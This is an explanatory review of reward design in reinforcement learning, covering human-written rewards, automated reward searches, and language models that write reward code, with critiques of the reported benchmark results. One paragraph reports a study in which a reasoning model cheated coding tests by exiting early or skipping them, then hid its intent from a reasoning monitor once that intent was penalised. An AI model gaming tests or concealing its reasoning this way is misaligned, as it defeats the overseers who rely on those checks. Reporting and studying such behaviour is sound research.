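A person, like an automatic search, can fit the reward too closely to one learner. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents under 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. One participant's reward function kept agents fed for about 139,000 steps on average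 with the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 with A2C.

The participants made this mistake themselves. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was right at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier dropped a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That figure may overstate the problem, since the dropped function had to do better with only one of the three. Even so, one participant dropped a function that would have scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

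This is all consistent with the optimal reward problem, which defines the best reward for a particular agent. Reusing that reward with a different agent causes problems. A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several gives an advantage to the algorithm used for tuning. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two versions of the reward, one to state the task and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. The researcher can then tune the learning version freely and judge every agent by the task version.

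### Tests, rubrics and judges for language models

Developers of language models also write rewards, though often indirectly. For programming tasks they write tests, and the model gets a reward if its code passes. For open-ended questions they may write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and have another model grade answers against it. Or they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a neural network to predict them, and use the network's output as the reward.

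Tests are the easiest of these to read, but a model can still get around them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained on programming tasks with tests as the reward. The model learned to collect the reward without solving the task, either by making the program exit before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing software skip them. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers added a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, a model under enough training pressure learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. People usually revise a reward by hand in this way, by watching the agent and adding a term against the behavior they see, but here the new term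 made the cheating harder to detect.

A learned judge can also have a low error on its training data and still lead to a very bad policy, mainly because training moves the agent towards behaviour that was rare in that data. The looping agent in *Value Internalization* failed for a similar reason. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes this weakness, though it also proves that the policy is guaranteed to be good, even in the worst case, if the judge's average error is low enough.

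### What a written rule allows

A designer can read a hand-written reward and calculate what it would give in a particular case. Knox and colleagues found the seven faulty driving rewards by adding up the terms for imaginary trips, without training any cars. Someone checking a neural-network judge has to feed it examples and look at the scores, and may never think of an example that would reveal a fault.

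A search can also produce a readable rule, such as the thirst penalty of 0.04, but Singh and colleagues had to work out afterwards why that penalty helped. A person who adds a penalty for thirst by hand can record the reason at the time. If the reason later stops applying, for example because the agent no longer needs water before it can eat, the designer knows which term to remove.

Writing a reward function by hand also lets the designer change one term and see what happens. This works best when the terms measure different things. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include damage to the car. Halving the collision penalty would also change how much that damage counts, so the designer first has to separate the two. More than half of Booth's participants wrote a formula that described the wrong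 task, even though it had only four numbers and few such complications.

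## Searching for rewards with evolution, program search and gradients

Barto and colleagues could test nearly every reward function on their grid because simulating a lifetime in the boxes world takes very little computing time. Training a simulated humanoid robot takes millions of steps for each candidate reward function, and a function with six weights that can each take ten values has a million possible versions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find a good reward function after training a thousand agents or fewer, and in some cases while training only one.

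### Tuning the weights

The simplest approach keeps the terms of a hand-written reward and searches only for their weights. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, did this for four simulated tasks. A four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid each had a task in which they had to travel, and in the fourth task a humanoid had to get up from the ground. The reward for each task is a weighted sum of up to four terms: speed or height, the effort of moving the joints, the force of impacts, and a bonus for staying alive.

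Their program, AutoRL, trains 100 agents at a time, and the first 100 get random weights. When an agent finishes training, AutoRL runs it 50 times and stores its average fitness alongside its weights. It then fits a statistical model to all the results so far. The model predicts the fitness of untried weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. AutoRL picks weights that look good, or that could be good but are still uncertain, and trains a new agent from scratch with them. The search stops after 1,000 agents. Faust and colleagues call this evolution, although no candidate is a mutated copy of another.

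AutoRL searched for reward weights using two fitness functions. One was the distance travelled or the height reached. The other was the total reward under the task's standard, hand-written weights, so the search was looking for one set of weights that would teach an agent to score well on another. Agents trained with AutoRL's weights scored higher on the standard reward than agents trained on it directly, so the standard reward was not the best one to learn from.

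Faust and colleagues also gave the same budget to a search that kept the standard reward and varied the learning algorithm's own settings, such as its learning rate, because a thousand attempts would probably improve on a single hand-tuned run whatever they varied. With the SAC learning algorithm, searching for rewards did better on all four tasks. The gap was largest for the travelling humanoid, where the improvement in distance was 489%. With PPO, another learning algorithm, searching for rewards did better only for the walker and the travelling humanoid.

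The search also found different rewards for the two algorithms. For a humanoid judged on distance, the best weights were 0.91 for speed and 0.34 for impacts with SAC, and 0.19 and 0.84 with PPO. Each pair comes from the single best agent in a search, and other weights might have done nearly as well, so the figures don't prove that the two algorithms need opposite weightings. The difference is consistent with Booth and colleagues' finding that changing the learning algorithm changed the ranking of reward functions.

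Standing up caused the most trouble. A standing humanoid is about 1.4 metres tall, but few agents got that high. Most stopped near 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. A fitness function that measured only whether the humanoid stood would have given nearly all of them zero, so the search could not have told better agents from worse ones. Faust and colleagues therefore used height, but none of the winning policies under that measure stood up fully, and the best of them settled into a crouch. When they used the standard reward as the fitness function, one policy did stand up fully, but it then kept falling over and standing up again.

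The earlier *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) applied AutoRL to a wheeled robot that navigates offices with a laser scanner. The robot learned two separate tasks, reaching a nearby goal and following a long path marked by waypoints. Here AutoRL chose new reward weights with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a distribution around the values that have done well, then moves and reshapes that distribution. After finding a reward, AutoRL kept it fixed and searched for the best layer sizes for the agent's neural network.

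All training took place in a simulation of one floor measuring 23 by 18 metres. In three larger buildings not used in training, the path-following robots succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a hand-tuned version. The figures for reaching a nearby goal were 89% and 86.5%. The gap on that task had been much wider during training, 0.90 against 0.54, so most of the advantage did not carry over to the new buildings. The hand-tuned robots also tended to alternate between driving forwards and backwards, which is risky because their scanners don't cover the area behind them. AutoRL changed the network as well as the reward, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the reward.

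The path-following search also chose how close the robot had to come to a waypoint to reach it. The fitness function used the same distance to count waypoints, so the search could have raised the score by making the test easier. It chose 0.371 metres, only slightly more than the robot's diameter, and this seems to have done little harm. Still, it is safer not to let the search change anything the fitness function depends on.

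A search over weights also can't add a term that the programmer left out.

### Evolving a program

Genetic programming lifts this restriction by searching over small programs. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, applied it to the hunger-and-thirst world. Each candidate is a program that takes facts about the agent's situation, such as whether it is thirsty, and computes a reward from them. An invented example looks like this:

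r = −H · (0.01 + 0.04 · T)

H is 1 when the agent is hungry and 0 when it is not, and T does the same for thirst. The agent gets −0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it has eaten. Singh and colleagues found the first two values with their grid search.

The computer makes new programs by crossover and mutation. In crossover, it cuts a piece out of one program and puts it into another. Suppose one parent is r = −H · 0.05, which ignores thirst, and the other is r = −(0.01 + 0.04 · T), which ignores hunger. Replacing the 0.05 in the first with the bracket from the second gives the program above. In mutation, the computer replaces a piece at random. It might turn T into x, the agent's column in the grid, so that a hungry agent loses more reward the further right it stands. That wouldn't help when the food may be in any corner.

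The computer scores each program by training agents on its rewards, in worlds with 12 possible arrangements of food and water, and counting the steps the agents spend fed. Programs that score well become parents of the next generation.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), a short companion paper, compared evolved programs with the best reward from Singh's grid search. Programs that could use only hunger and thirst did better because they could contain any number, not just the values on the grid. Programs that could also use the agent's position lagged behind until about the tenth generation, then did slightly better still. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, slowed progress only a little, so the search had apparently learned to ignore them. The experiment can't show whether the method would cope with the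 thousands of irrelevant inputs from a robot's camera.

William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes in his entry for Niekum and colleagues that the improvement was statistically significant but seems slight in an unchanging world, and that it was larger when the world changed during an agent's life or when lives were short.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding potential-based bonuses doesn't change which policy is best, and Niekum points out that an agent can eventually "learn away" the effect of such a bonus. Evolved programs don't have this guarantee, so one can define a different problem, whose best policy may not be the best way to get food. The search can't rule out a bad program in advance and can only detect it by its low score.

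Random editing is also inefficient because mutations aren't biased toward improving a program, and the computer has to train agents to find out whether each one helped or hurt. Programs also tend to accumulate pieces with no effect, such as x − x, because these don't lower the score.

Later work applied the idea to larger tasks. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an evolving formula computes the reward for agents with neural-network policies, and each agent's fitness is its total ordinary task reward over an episode. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the tests included simulated robots and Atari games, and the aim was reward functions people could interpret.

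### Changing the reward during training

AutoRL and genetic programming both train an agent, record its score and start the next one from scratch. Population-based training keeps what the agents have learned. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) presents it as a general way to adjust a learning program's settings, which can include the reward.

1. Create a population of agents. Give each one a neural network with random weights and its own reward settings, such as the number of points for each event in a game.
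2. Train every agent for a while under its own reward.
3. Measure how well each agent now performs, using the same fitness function for all of them.
4. When an agent has trained long enough since its last change for learning to have had an effect, compare it with the others. If it is doing badly, overwrite its network and its reward settings with those of a better agent.
5. Change the copied reward settings slightly at random.
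6. Continue training from the copied network, and return to step 2.

Each agent can train at its own speed and, at step 4, compare itself with the latest results from the others, so no computer sits idle waiting for the slowest agent.

The best-known use of this method for rewards is the capture-the-flag project that Gwern described. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) describes agents that received only screen pixels and the game's points. Each agent learned from its own point values for game events, and the outer loop adjusted those values.

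Suppose one agent gives itself 1 point for tagging an opponent and 1 for capturing a flag. It tags twenty opponents, captures no flags and loses, with a reward of 20. Another agent gives itself 0.2 for a tag and 5 for a flag. It tags five opponents, captures two flags and wins, with a reward of 11. The losing agent has the higher reward, but the two totals can't be meaningfully compared because they are on different scales. The outer loop compares wins, so it replaces the first agent with a copy of the second. The copy might then continue with 0.22 for a tag and 4.6 for a flag.

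In a large tournament, the trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as their opponents and as their teammates. The agents also had a new network design that let them plan over several timescales, so their win rate doesn't measure the effect of the evolved rewards alone.

In population-based training, a copy starts with everything its parent has learned, unlike an animal's offspring. This saves a great deal of training but makes the final reward values harder to reuse, because they are only the end of the schedule the agent trained under. The agent may have learned to find its way around the map when tags were worth a lot, and to defend its flag after they had become worth little. A new agent trained from scratch under the final values skips those stages and may turn out differently.

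The method can also discard a good reward. An agent's score at step 4 depends on its network as well as its reward settings, so the method may overwrite an agent that has excellent settings but a network that has learned slowly. Longer intervals between comparisons reduce this risk, but they leave time for fewer changes to the reward. A reward whose benefits appear only late in training is at a disadvantage in any comparison made before then.

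### Following the gradient

Each of these searches gets only a score from a trained agent. The score doesn't show which change to the reward would have improved it, so the search has to try a change and train again. If the agent's learning process is differentiable, gradients can show how to change the reward to improve the score.

Sorg and colleagues had already done this in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, but their method worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead, as *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) notes. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) developed a version for agents that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Their reward function is a neural network, or any other formula with adjustable numbers, which we call η. We call the numbers in the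 agent's policy θ.

A policy gradient method updates the policy like this:

θ′ = θ + α · g(θ, η), where g(θ, η) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ(η)

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Gₜ(η) is the total reward from that step onwards. The update therefore pushes hardest towards actions that came before a lot of reward. If a change in η raises the reward for reaching water, Gₜ grows for every action on the way to the water, and the new policy θ′ takes those actions more often.

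The next question is whether that was an improvement. Let J(θ′) be the average fitness of an agent with the new policy. The reward affects fitness only by changing the policy, so the chain rule gives:

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ · dθ′/dη = dJ/dθ′ · α · ∂g/∂η

The first factor is how much the fitness changes when the new policy changes, which the program estimates by letting the agent act with the new policy. The rest is how much the policy update changes when the reward changes, which it can calculate. It then adjusts the reward, with a step size β:

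η ← η + β · dJ/dη

Suppose, for example, that a thirsty agent walks to the water with probability θ = 0.5 and receives a reward of η = 1 for doing so. The expected reward is θ · η, so its slope with respect to θ is η. With α = 0.1, the update gives θ′ = 0.5 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.6. If fitness rises by 20 meals for each full unit of θ′, then dJ/dη = 20 · 0.1 = 2, so an extra 0.1 of reward would have brought 0.2 more meals. With β = 0.05, the reward goes up from 1 to 1.1. If trips to the water had reduced the number of meals, the slope would have been negative and the reward would have gone down. This calculation gives the right direction without training a second agent under a different reward.

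The calculation so far covers one update, but a lifetime contains thousands, and the reward influences all of them. With a single policy number, the effect of the reward on the policy grows from one update to the next as follows:

dθₖ₊₁/dη = (1 + α · ∂g/∂θₖ) · dθₖ/dη + α · ∂g/∂η

The last term is the direct effect of the reward on the current update. The term before it carries forward the effect on all earlier updates, multiplied by a factor that is usually close to 1. Over a long life these factors multiply. If each one is 1.01, an early effect is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 updates, and small errors swamp the calculation. If each is 0.99, the effect shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size, and the early part of life has almost no influence on the calculation. The program also has to store or recompute the policy at every update it traces back through.

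The usual compromise is to trace back through only the last few updates, which again favours rewards with quick effects. In the harsher boxes experiment, a calculation covering a few hundred steps would have found no benefit in rewarding practice on the empty boxes. One remedy is to train another network to estimate the fitness still to come in the part of the life that the calculation leaves out, but the quality of the reward then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

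Zheng and colleagues returned to the optimal reward problem in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), using a gradient method that learns one reward function over many lifetimes. Each lifetime contained several episodes, and the reward for an event could change during the lifetime. The learned rewards led agents both to explore and to exploit what they had found. In some sets of tasks, the rewards encouraged something like curiosity, even though nobody had written in a bonus for novelty the way Singh and colleagues had in the worm world.

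The learned rewards also helped agents that had different actions available or used a different learning algorithm. Copying a trained policy to such agents failed. Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that a reward captures what to do and a policy captures how to do it. An agent whose controls have changed can still use a reward for finding food, but not instructions for the old controls.

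Zheng and colleagues tested whether a reward can help a new learner, not whether it is the best reward for that learner. Their result is therefore consistent with Booth's finding that the ranking of reward functions depends on the learning algorithm. They describe their experiments as proofs of concept.

Gradient search improves the current reward function in small steps, so it can get stuck where every small change makes the function worse but a large one would help. It also can't move from one kind of formula to another the way crossover can.

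### What recent systems have kept

Systems from the past year still generate candidates, train agents and keep the best rewards, but many no longer edit the candidates at random. *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation, with each candidate written in Python. The search starts from a simple reward with a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for the distance to the goal. A language model mutates each candidate by reading its code and a record of how the trained agent performed, then proposing new terms, new weights or a different formula. This single operation combines tuning weights and evolving programs, which were separate methods in 2010 and 2019.

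Crossover is also still in use. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives a language model several reward functions, along with the values that each of their terms took during training, and asks it to look for ideas that the high-scoring functions share and to combine their best terms. Niekum's program instead chose at random which piece to transplant. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) cites both the genetic programming paper by Niekum and colleagues and Eureka, an early system in which a language model wrote the reward code.

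Searches without a language model are still used when little information is available. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* deals with cases where the designer receives only a single score from some environments, for reasons such as privacy. The agent trains in a few environments that the designer can observe fully, and an evolutionary search adjusts the reward using scores from the others. The gradient method above would need a record of what the agent did in those other environments, but an evolutionary search needs only the score. Scoring agents outside their training environments also makes it harder for a reward to succeed by fitting the quirks of one environment, which may be part of what happened to the office robot.

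### Reading the rewards that a search finds

A list of weights is the easiest result to inspect. For the robot that had to reach a nearby goal, the search by Chiang and colleagues produced this reward:

| Event or measurement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.446 |
| Each metre between the robot and its goal | −0.333 |
| Each metre between the robot and the nearest obstacle | +0.671 |
| Turning, for each radian per second | −0.153 |
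| Collision | −0.120 |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 |

In one reward function, the penalty for a collision is only about a quarter of the penalty for a single time step. The robot still has a reason to avoid obstacles, because it also earns more at every step for keeping its distance from them. In the path-following reward, by contrast, the penalty is 34.158 for a collision and only 0.035 for a time step. Both robots avoided obstacles well, and the numbers don't explain why the two searches produced such different collision penalties.

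These numbers allow the kind of test that Knox and colleagues used on self-driving cars. Suppose the robot stands still, 2 metres from its goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle. At each step it gets 1.342 for its distance from the obstacle, loses 0.666 for its distance from the goal and loses 0.446 for the time, for a net gain of 0.23. The robot acts five times a second, so after 14 seconds of standing still it has collected as much as the bonus for reaching the goal. The trained robots usually did go to their goals. Discounting makes a long wait worth less than this sum, and the agents may never have discovered that waiting brought reward. But a designer can notice the possibility with a minute of arithmetic and test for it before anyone uses the robot.

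A reader can test an evolved program the same way, by putting in the values and calculating the result. The invented formula with H and T is as clear as a table of weights, but a reader first has to simplify a long program full of pieces that cancel out, and even then may not see why it multiplies position by thirst.

Population-based training can produce reward values as simple as those in the table, such as a fixed number of points for a flag or a tag. These values describe what the agent was learning from at the end of training. To understand why it behaves as it does, a reader would also need the earlier values that it and its ancestors had, and when each set was replaced.

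Researchers can't read a neural network reward function line by line as they would code, but they can feed it situations and record the output, or watch what agents do under it. Zheng and colleagues recognised curiosity by watching their agents. The reward their function gives for the same event can also change over an agent's lifetime. To find out whether it rewards standing still, a designer would have to construct that situation with a plausible history before it, then repeat the test with other histories.

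## Language models that write and revise reward code

A language model that can program can also write a reward function if it has a description of the task and the names of the quantities the simulator measures. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks and to revise them after seeing the results of training agents with them. Researchers still compare newer systems with Eureka.

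### Eureka's loop

The loop has the same structure as the one in the boxes experiment, except that a language model chooses which reward functions to try next.

1. Describe the task. GPT-4 gets a short description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. The benchmark's own reward function is left out.
2. Write 16 reward functions. GPT-4 answers the same prompt 16 times, each time with a Python program. Some of the programs crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
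3. Train an agent under each program that runs. The simulator runs on graphics processors, which can make training up to a thousand times faster.
4. Score the trained agents with the task's own fitness function, such as whether the robot completed the task.
5. Summarise the best program's training run as text. The summary lists the value of each reward term, and the task score, at several points during training. It can show, for example, that one term never changed and so taught the agent nothing.
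6. Give GPT-4 the best program and its summary, ask for 16 revisions, and return to step 3.

A search lasts five rounds, or 80 programs. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, which makes 400 programs.

They print one reward function and its revisions for the task of turning an object in a robot hand to a target orientation. GPT-4's first version rewarded the right orientation but also added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping away from the object. A revision replaced this term with one that grows as the fingertip gets closer. Other revisions made the orientation term steeper, added a penalty for spinning the object, and gave the three terms different weights.

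Both the text summary and the repeated revision helped. On the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, the average score fell by 28.6% when Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, without the values of the separate reward terms. The best of 32 first attempts also did worse than the best reward from 16 first attempts followed by 16 revisions.

### How strong the human rewards were

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those that came with the benchmarks, which were written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They trained five new agents under each final reward and averaged the best score each agent reached at any of ten checkpoints. According to their summary, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it matches 24 of the 29 tasks, and the detailed results count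 24 on which Eureka did at least about as well as the human reward.

Eureka won even though one part of the setup somewhat favoured the human rewards. All agents learned with the same algorithm, PPO, with settings the benchmark designers had tuned for those rewards. Booth and colleagues found that such settings can completely change which reward function works best.

Eureka made 400 attempts at each task, all optimized for the score used in the final comparison. The human rewards were not optimized this way. Faust and colleagues had already beaten standard hand-written rewards by changing only their weights, so a weight search with the same budget might have narrowed Eureka's lead. On several two-handed tasks, starting Eureka from the human reward produced a result that beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka every time. Ma and colleagues, who ran this test, suggest that people usually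 know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a new comparison in which Qwen3-Max wrote the rewards for every automatic method. The paper's own system, also called R2E, changes Eureka's loop in two ways. Eureka builds each round only on the best reward from the round before, so one bad round can make it lose a good design. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far and builds on those. It also uses three prompts, which Chang and colleagues call roles. The Explorer prompt calls for reward terms unlike the existing ones, the Guardian prompt for small changes that steady the training, and the Evolver prompt for a combination of two good rewards with some variation. The Explorer produces 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth and last, when the other two roles produce eight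 each.

Chang and colleagues tested 14 tasks and trained five agents under each final reward. They report that R2E had the highest average score on every task. For the six Isaac Gym tasks, they also give a normalised score, where 0 is the result of training on the bare task score and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. They compared R2E with Eureka, RF-Agent and REvolve, an evolutionary system that they ran without its usual human feedback. The second column of numbers below leaves out the task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

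| Source of the reward | Average of six tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(These figures follow from the scores for the separate tasks. For REvolve, Chang and colleagues print an average of 1.85, which doesn't match its six scores.)

The human-written reward for the cabinet task was very weak. Agents trained on it scored 0.123, while R2E's agents scored a perfect 1, more than eight times as high. R2E's advantage averages 36% on the other five tasks and is under 1% on one of them, which uses a walking robot called Anymal.

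Eureka also did worse in Chang and colleagues' tests than in the original 2023 study, where it matched or beat the human reward on every Isaac Gym task. On a task with a robot hand, Eureka scored 4.93 and the human reward scored 6.94, although the scores varied a lot between training runs. Chang and colleagues used a different language model and allowed Eureka 80 candidates per task instead of 400. Either change could explain the difference.

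R2E's results depended on the number of candidates. On the task of making a four-legged "ant" run, the human reward scored 6.33. R2E's best reward scored 4.83 after 16 candidates and 5.76 after 48, and it beat the human reward only after the full 80, with a score of 7.26. On another hand task, 16 candidates were enough to beat the human reward by a wide margin. "Human-level" therefore means something different from task to task, depending on how carefully someone designed the human reward.

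*EvoNav* used the human-written reward from CrowdNav++, a published navigation system. A simulated robot has to cross a square 12 metres wide among up to 20 moving people. It reached its goal in 89.4% of trials with the human reward and 93.2% with EvoNav's. The collision rate fell from 7.9% to 4.5%. The robots had the same network and training procedure, so the difference came from the reward. With Eureka's reward, the robot reached its goal in 86.7% of trials, less often than with the human reward. With the reward from CARD, another system in which a language model writes rewards, it did so in 91.4%.

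EvoNav's advantage over the human reward is 3.9 percentage points. In the same paper's comparison of language models, the success rate for CrowdNav++, the human baseline, is 84.3% instead of 89.4%, and EvoNav's with the same language model is 91.2% instead of 93.2%. EvoNav was ahead both times, but the baseline's 5.1-point change is larger than EvoNav's 3.9-point advantage. The paper gives error margins but not the number of training runs they come from.

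EvoNav searches for rewards in three stages, and the first two save computing time. The first stage takes eight candidates through ten generations without training any agents. Using recordings of 100 scenes with ten robot paths each, it checks whether a candidate ranks the paths in roughly the same order as a simple rule that puts success above partial progress and partial progress above collision. The second stage trains small policies for 8,000 steps over 16 rounds of revision, and the third trains full policies for ten million steps over three rounds. A reward from the first stage alone gave a success rate of 90.1%, about the same as the human-designed reward, and the second stage raised it to 92.9%. The third stage added little to the success rate but reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%.

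### The score that selects and the score that gets reported

Eureka and R2E select rewards by the benchmark's task score and then report the same score. Both train new agents before reporting it, so a reward can't score well just because one training run was lucky. Retraining doesn't help if the score leaves something out or the reward suits a quirk of the simulator, because the new agents are trained in the same simulator and judged by the same score.

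The search settings can also be tuned to the benchmark. When Chang and colleagues had R2E store 16 good rewards instead of five, its score on the ant task fell from 7.26 to 3.84, far below the human-written reward's score. Five was the best size they tried, and they compared sizes on four of the tasks in their main results.

*EvoNav* reports worse results for its evolved reward than for the human reward on some measures. The robot spent more time in places that people were about to walk into, with an intrusion score of 7.71 compared with 4.18 for the human reward. When the simulated people behaved more predictably, the scores were 8.89 and 3.06. In the last two stages of the search, a language model received each candidate's success rate, travel time, path length, intrusion score and distance from people, and ranked the candidates on all of them together. Nobody had specified how much intrusion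 one more successful trip was worth, so the language model's ranking settled that trade-off.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) describes a search for rewards that train a language model to reason, with the selection made on test data. The search trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Every run used three hand-written rewards, two for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags and one for a correct answer. A larger model, Kimi K2, wrote ten extra reward functions in each of five rounds. The program combined each of these 50 functions with the hand-written rewards, trained the small model on each combination for 500 steps and ranked the results. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

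With the hand-written rewards alone, the small model answered 43.8% of the test questions correctly. The best single extra reward raised this to 64.9%, and the best combination of five to 66.0%. Two more training runs with the same five rewards gave 65.2% and 62.7%.

Ahmadi and colleagues mostly report these results as F1, a measure that they say balances correct answers against correct formatting. They count every question as correct, wrong or unreadable. If a is the share of correct answers, the wrong and unreadable ones together make up 1 − a, and the formula for F1 becomes

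F1 = 2a / (2a + (1 − a)) = 2a / (1 + a)

F1 therefore always ranks two rewards in the same order as plain accuracy does. The rise in F1 from 0.609 to 0.795 is the same improvement as the rise in accuracy from 43.8% to 66.0%, expressed on a different scale.

All of these figures and the ranking come from the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. Before each new round, Kimi K2 received the test scores of all earlier rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues then used the same scores to build the combinations, which they tested on the same questions. They could have set aside some of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions for choosing rewards and kept the test set for the final evaluation.

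Selecting the highest-scoring reward favors lucky ones, but this probably explains little of the reported 22-point gain. With 1,319 questions, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of 50 equally good rewards would on average score about 3 points above its true accuracy. Luck in training adds some uncertainty, especially because Ahmadi and colleagues trained the baseline only once.

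The weak baseline is a more serious problem. The hand-written rewards gave up to 5 points for correct tags and only 3 for a correct answer, and nobody searched for better weights. The test also counted a correct answer as a failure if it was outside the tags. One combination of three extra rewards scored 58.5% under this rule but 67.7% when Ahmadi and colleagues accepted answers anywhere in the text, which put it level with the larger combinations. They don't report the lenient score for the baseline, or any score for the Llama model before training. Some of the 22-point gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better arithmetic.

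Ahmadi and colleagues credit the gain to the feedback between rounds, but they didn't test this directly. Average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, but each round had only ten rewards, so one complete failure would lower the average by more than this increase. They also trained the model with five rewards drawn at random from the 50, and its accuracy fell to 2.4%. The five included a reward that had already ruined training on its own, so the result mainly shows how much damage one bad reward can do. A better test would have been to have Kimi K2 write 50 rewards without feedback, much as Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first attempts.

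In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) tested their reward on tasks they had not used in the search. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert while a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For each action in each situation, this network produces a number x, which is positive if the expert takes that action there more often than the agent and negative if the agent takes it more often. A reward assignment function then turns x into a reward. Researchers had derived several such functions from theory, including ln(1 + eˣ), which is used in a method called GAIL.

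Chirra and colleagues started with four of these human formulas. They gave GPT-4.1-mini random pairs of formulas with their scores and asked it to combine each pair into something better. The fitness function measured how far the trained agent's behaviour was from the expert's. After three hours and 200 candidates, all tested on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, the best formula was

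r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

where sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The reward always lies between 0 and 1. When the agent does something exactly as often as the expert, x is 0, and the new formula gives 0.25 and GAIL's gives 0.69. At x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random play, GAIL's formula still gives 0.13, almost a fifth of that amount. The new one gives 0.002, less than a hundredth of its value at 0. Chirra and colleagues think that GAIL makes training less stable by rewarding poor behaviour in this way.

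On Space Invaders itself, agents trained with the new formula scored 12.5% higher than agents trained with GAIL, the best of the four human methods. On two other games, the new formula beat all four. On five simulated robot tasks, it had the highest mean score, but its median was slightly below that of AIRL, which uses x itself as the reward. These results are averages over 16 training runs. The new formula also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with a learning algorithm that Chirra and colleagues hadn't used in the search.

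Chirra and colleagues tried five ways of training the second network. The new formula had the better average in three of them, including the one they had used during the search, and GAIL did better in the other two. The human formulas were general-purpose and nobody had tuned them for these tasks, but nobody had tuned the new formula for the other games or the robots either. That makes this the cleanest of the comparisons, although the search covered only one small part of the reward, the step from x to a number.

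Chirra and colleagues also repeated the search. A second run on Space Invaders produced curves of very similar shape, and the same formula was among the five best from a run on another game, Breakout. The result doesn't seem to depend on one lucky search.

### What the language model adds to the search

The most visible change from the older methods is the smaller number of trials. AutoRL used 1,000 agents to tune a few weights, whereas Eureka wrote whole programs for robot hands with 400 candidates per task, and R2E did the same with 80. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but it is fairly clear that language models need fewer trials because they have been trained on a great deal of code and text about robots, so they rarely suggest changes as pointless as many random mutations.

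A language model can also learn from failed rewards. In one of R2E's two-handed lifting tasks, all 16 rewards in the first round scored zero, so an ordinary evolutionary search would have had no basis for choosing one as a parent. The language model still had their code, and Chang and colleagues report that the Explorer prompt then produced a reward that worked. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the prompt recovers from such failures.

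Asking for unusual rewards produced mostly bad ones, though, and R2E needed training runs to find the exceptions. On one of the hand tasks, rewards from the Explorer prompt averaged 4.9, while those from the cautious Guardian prompt averaged 18.8. The human reward scored 11.4.

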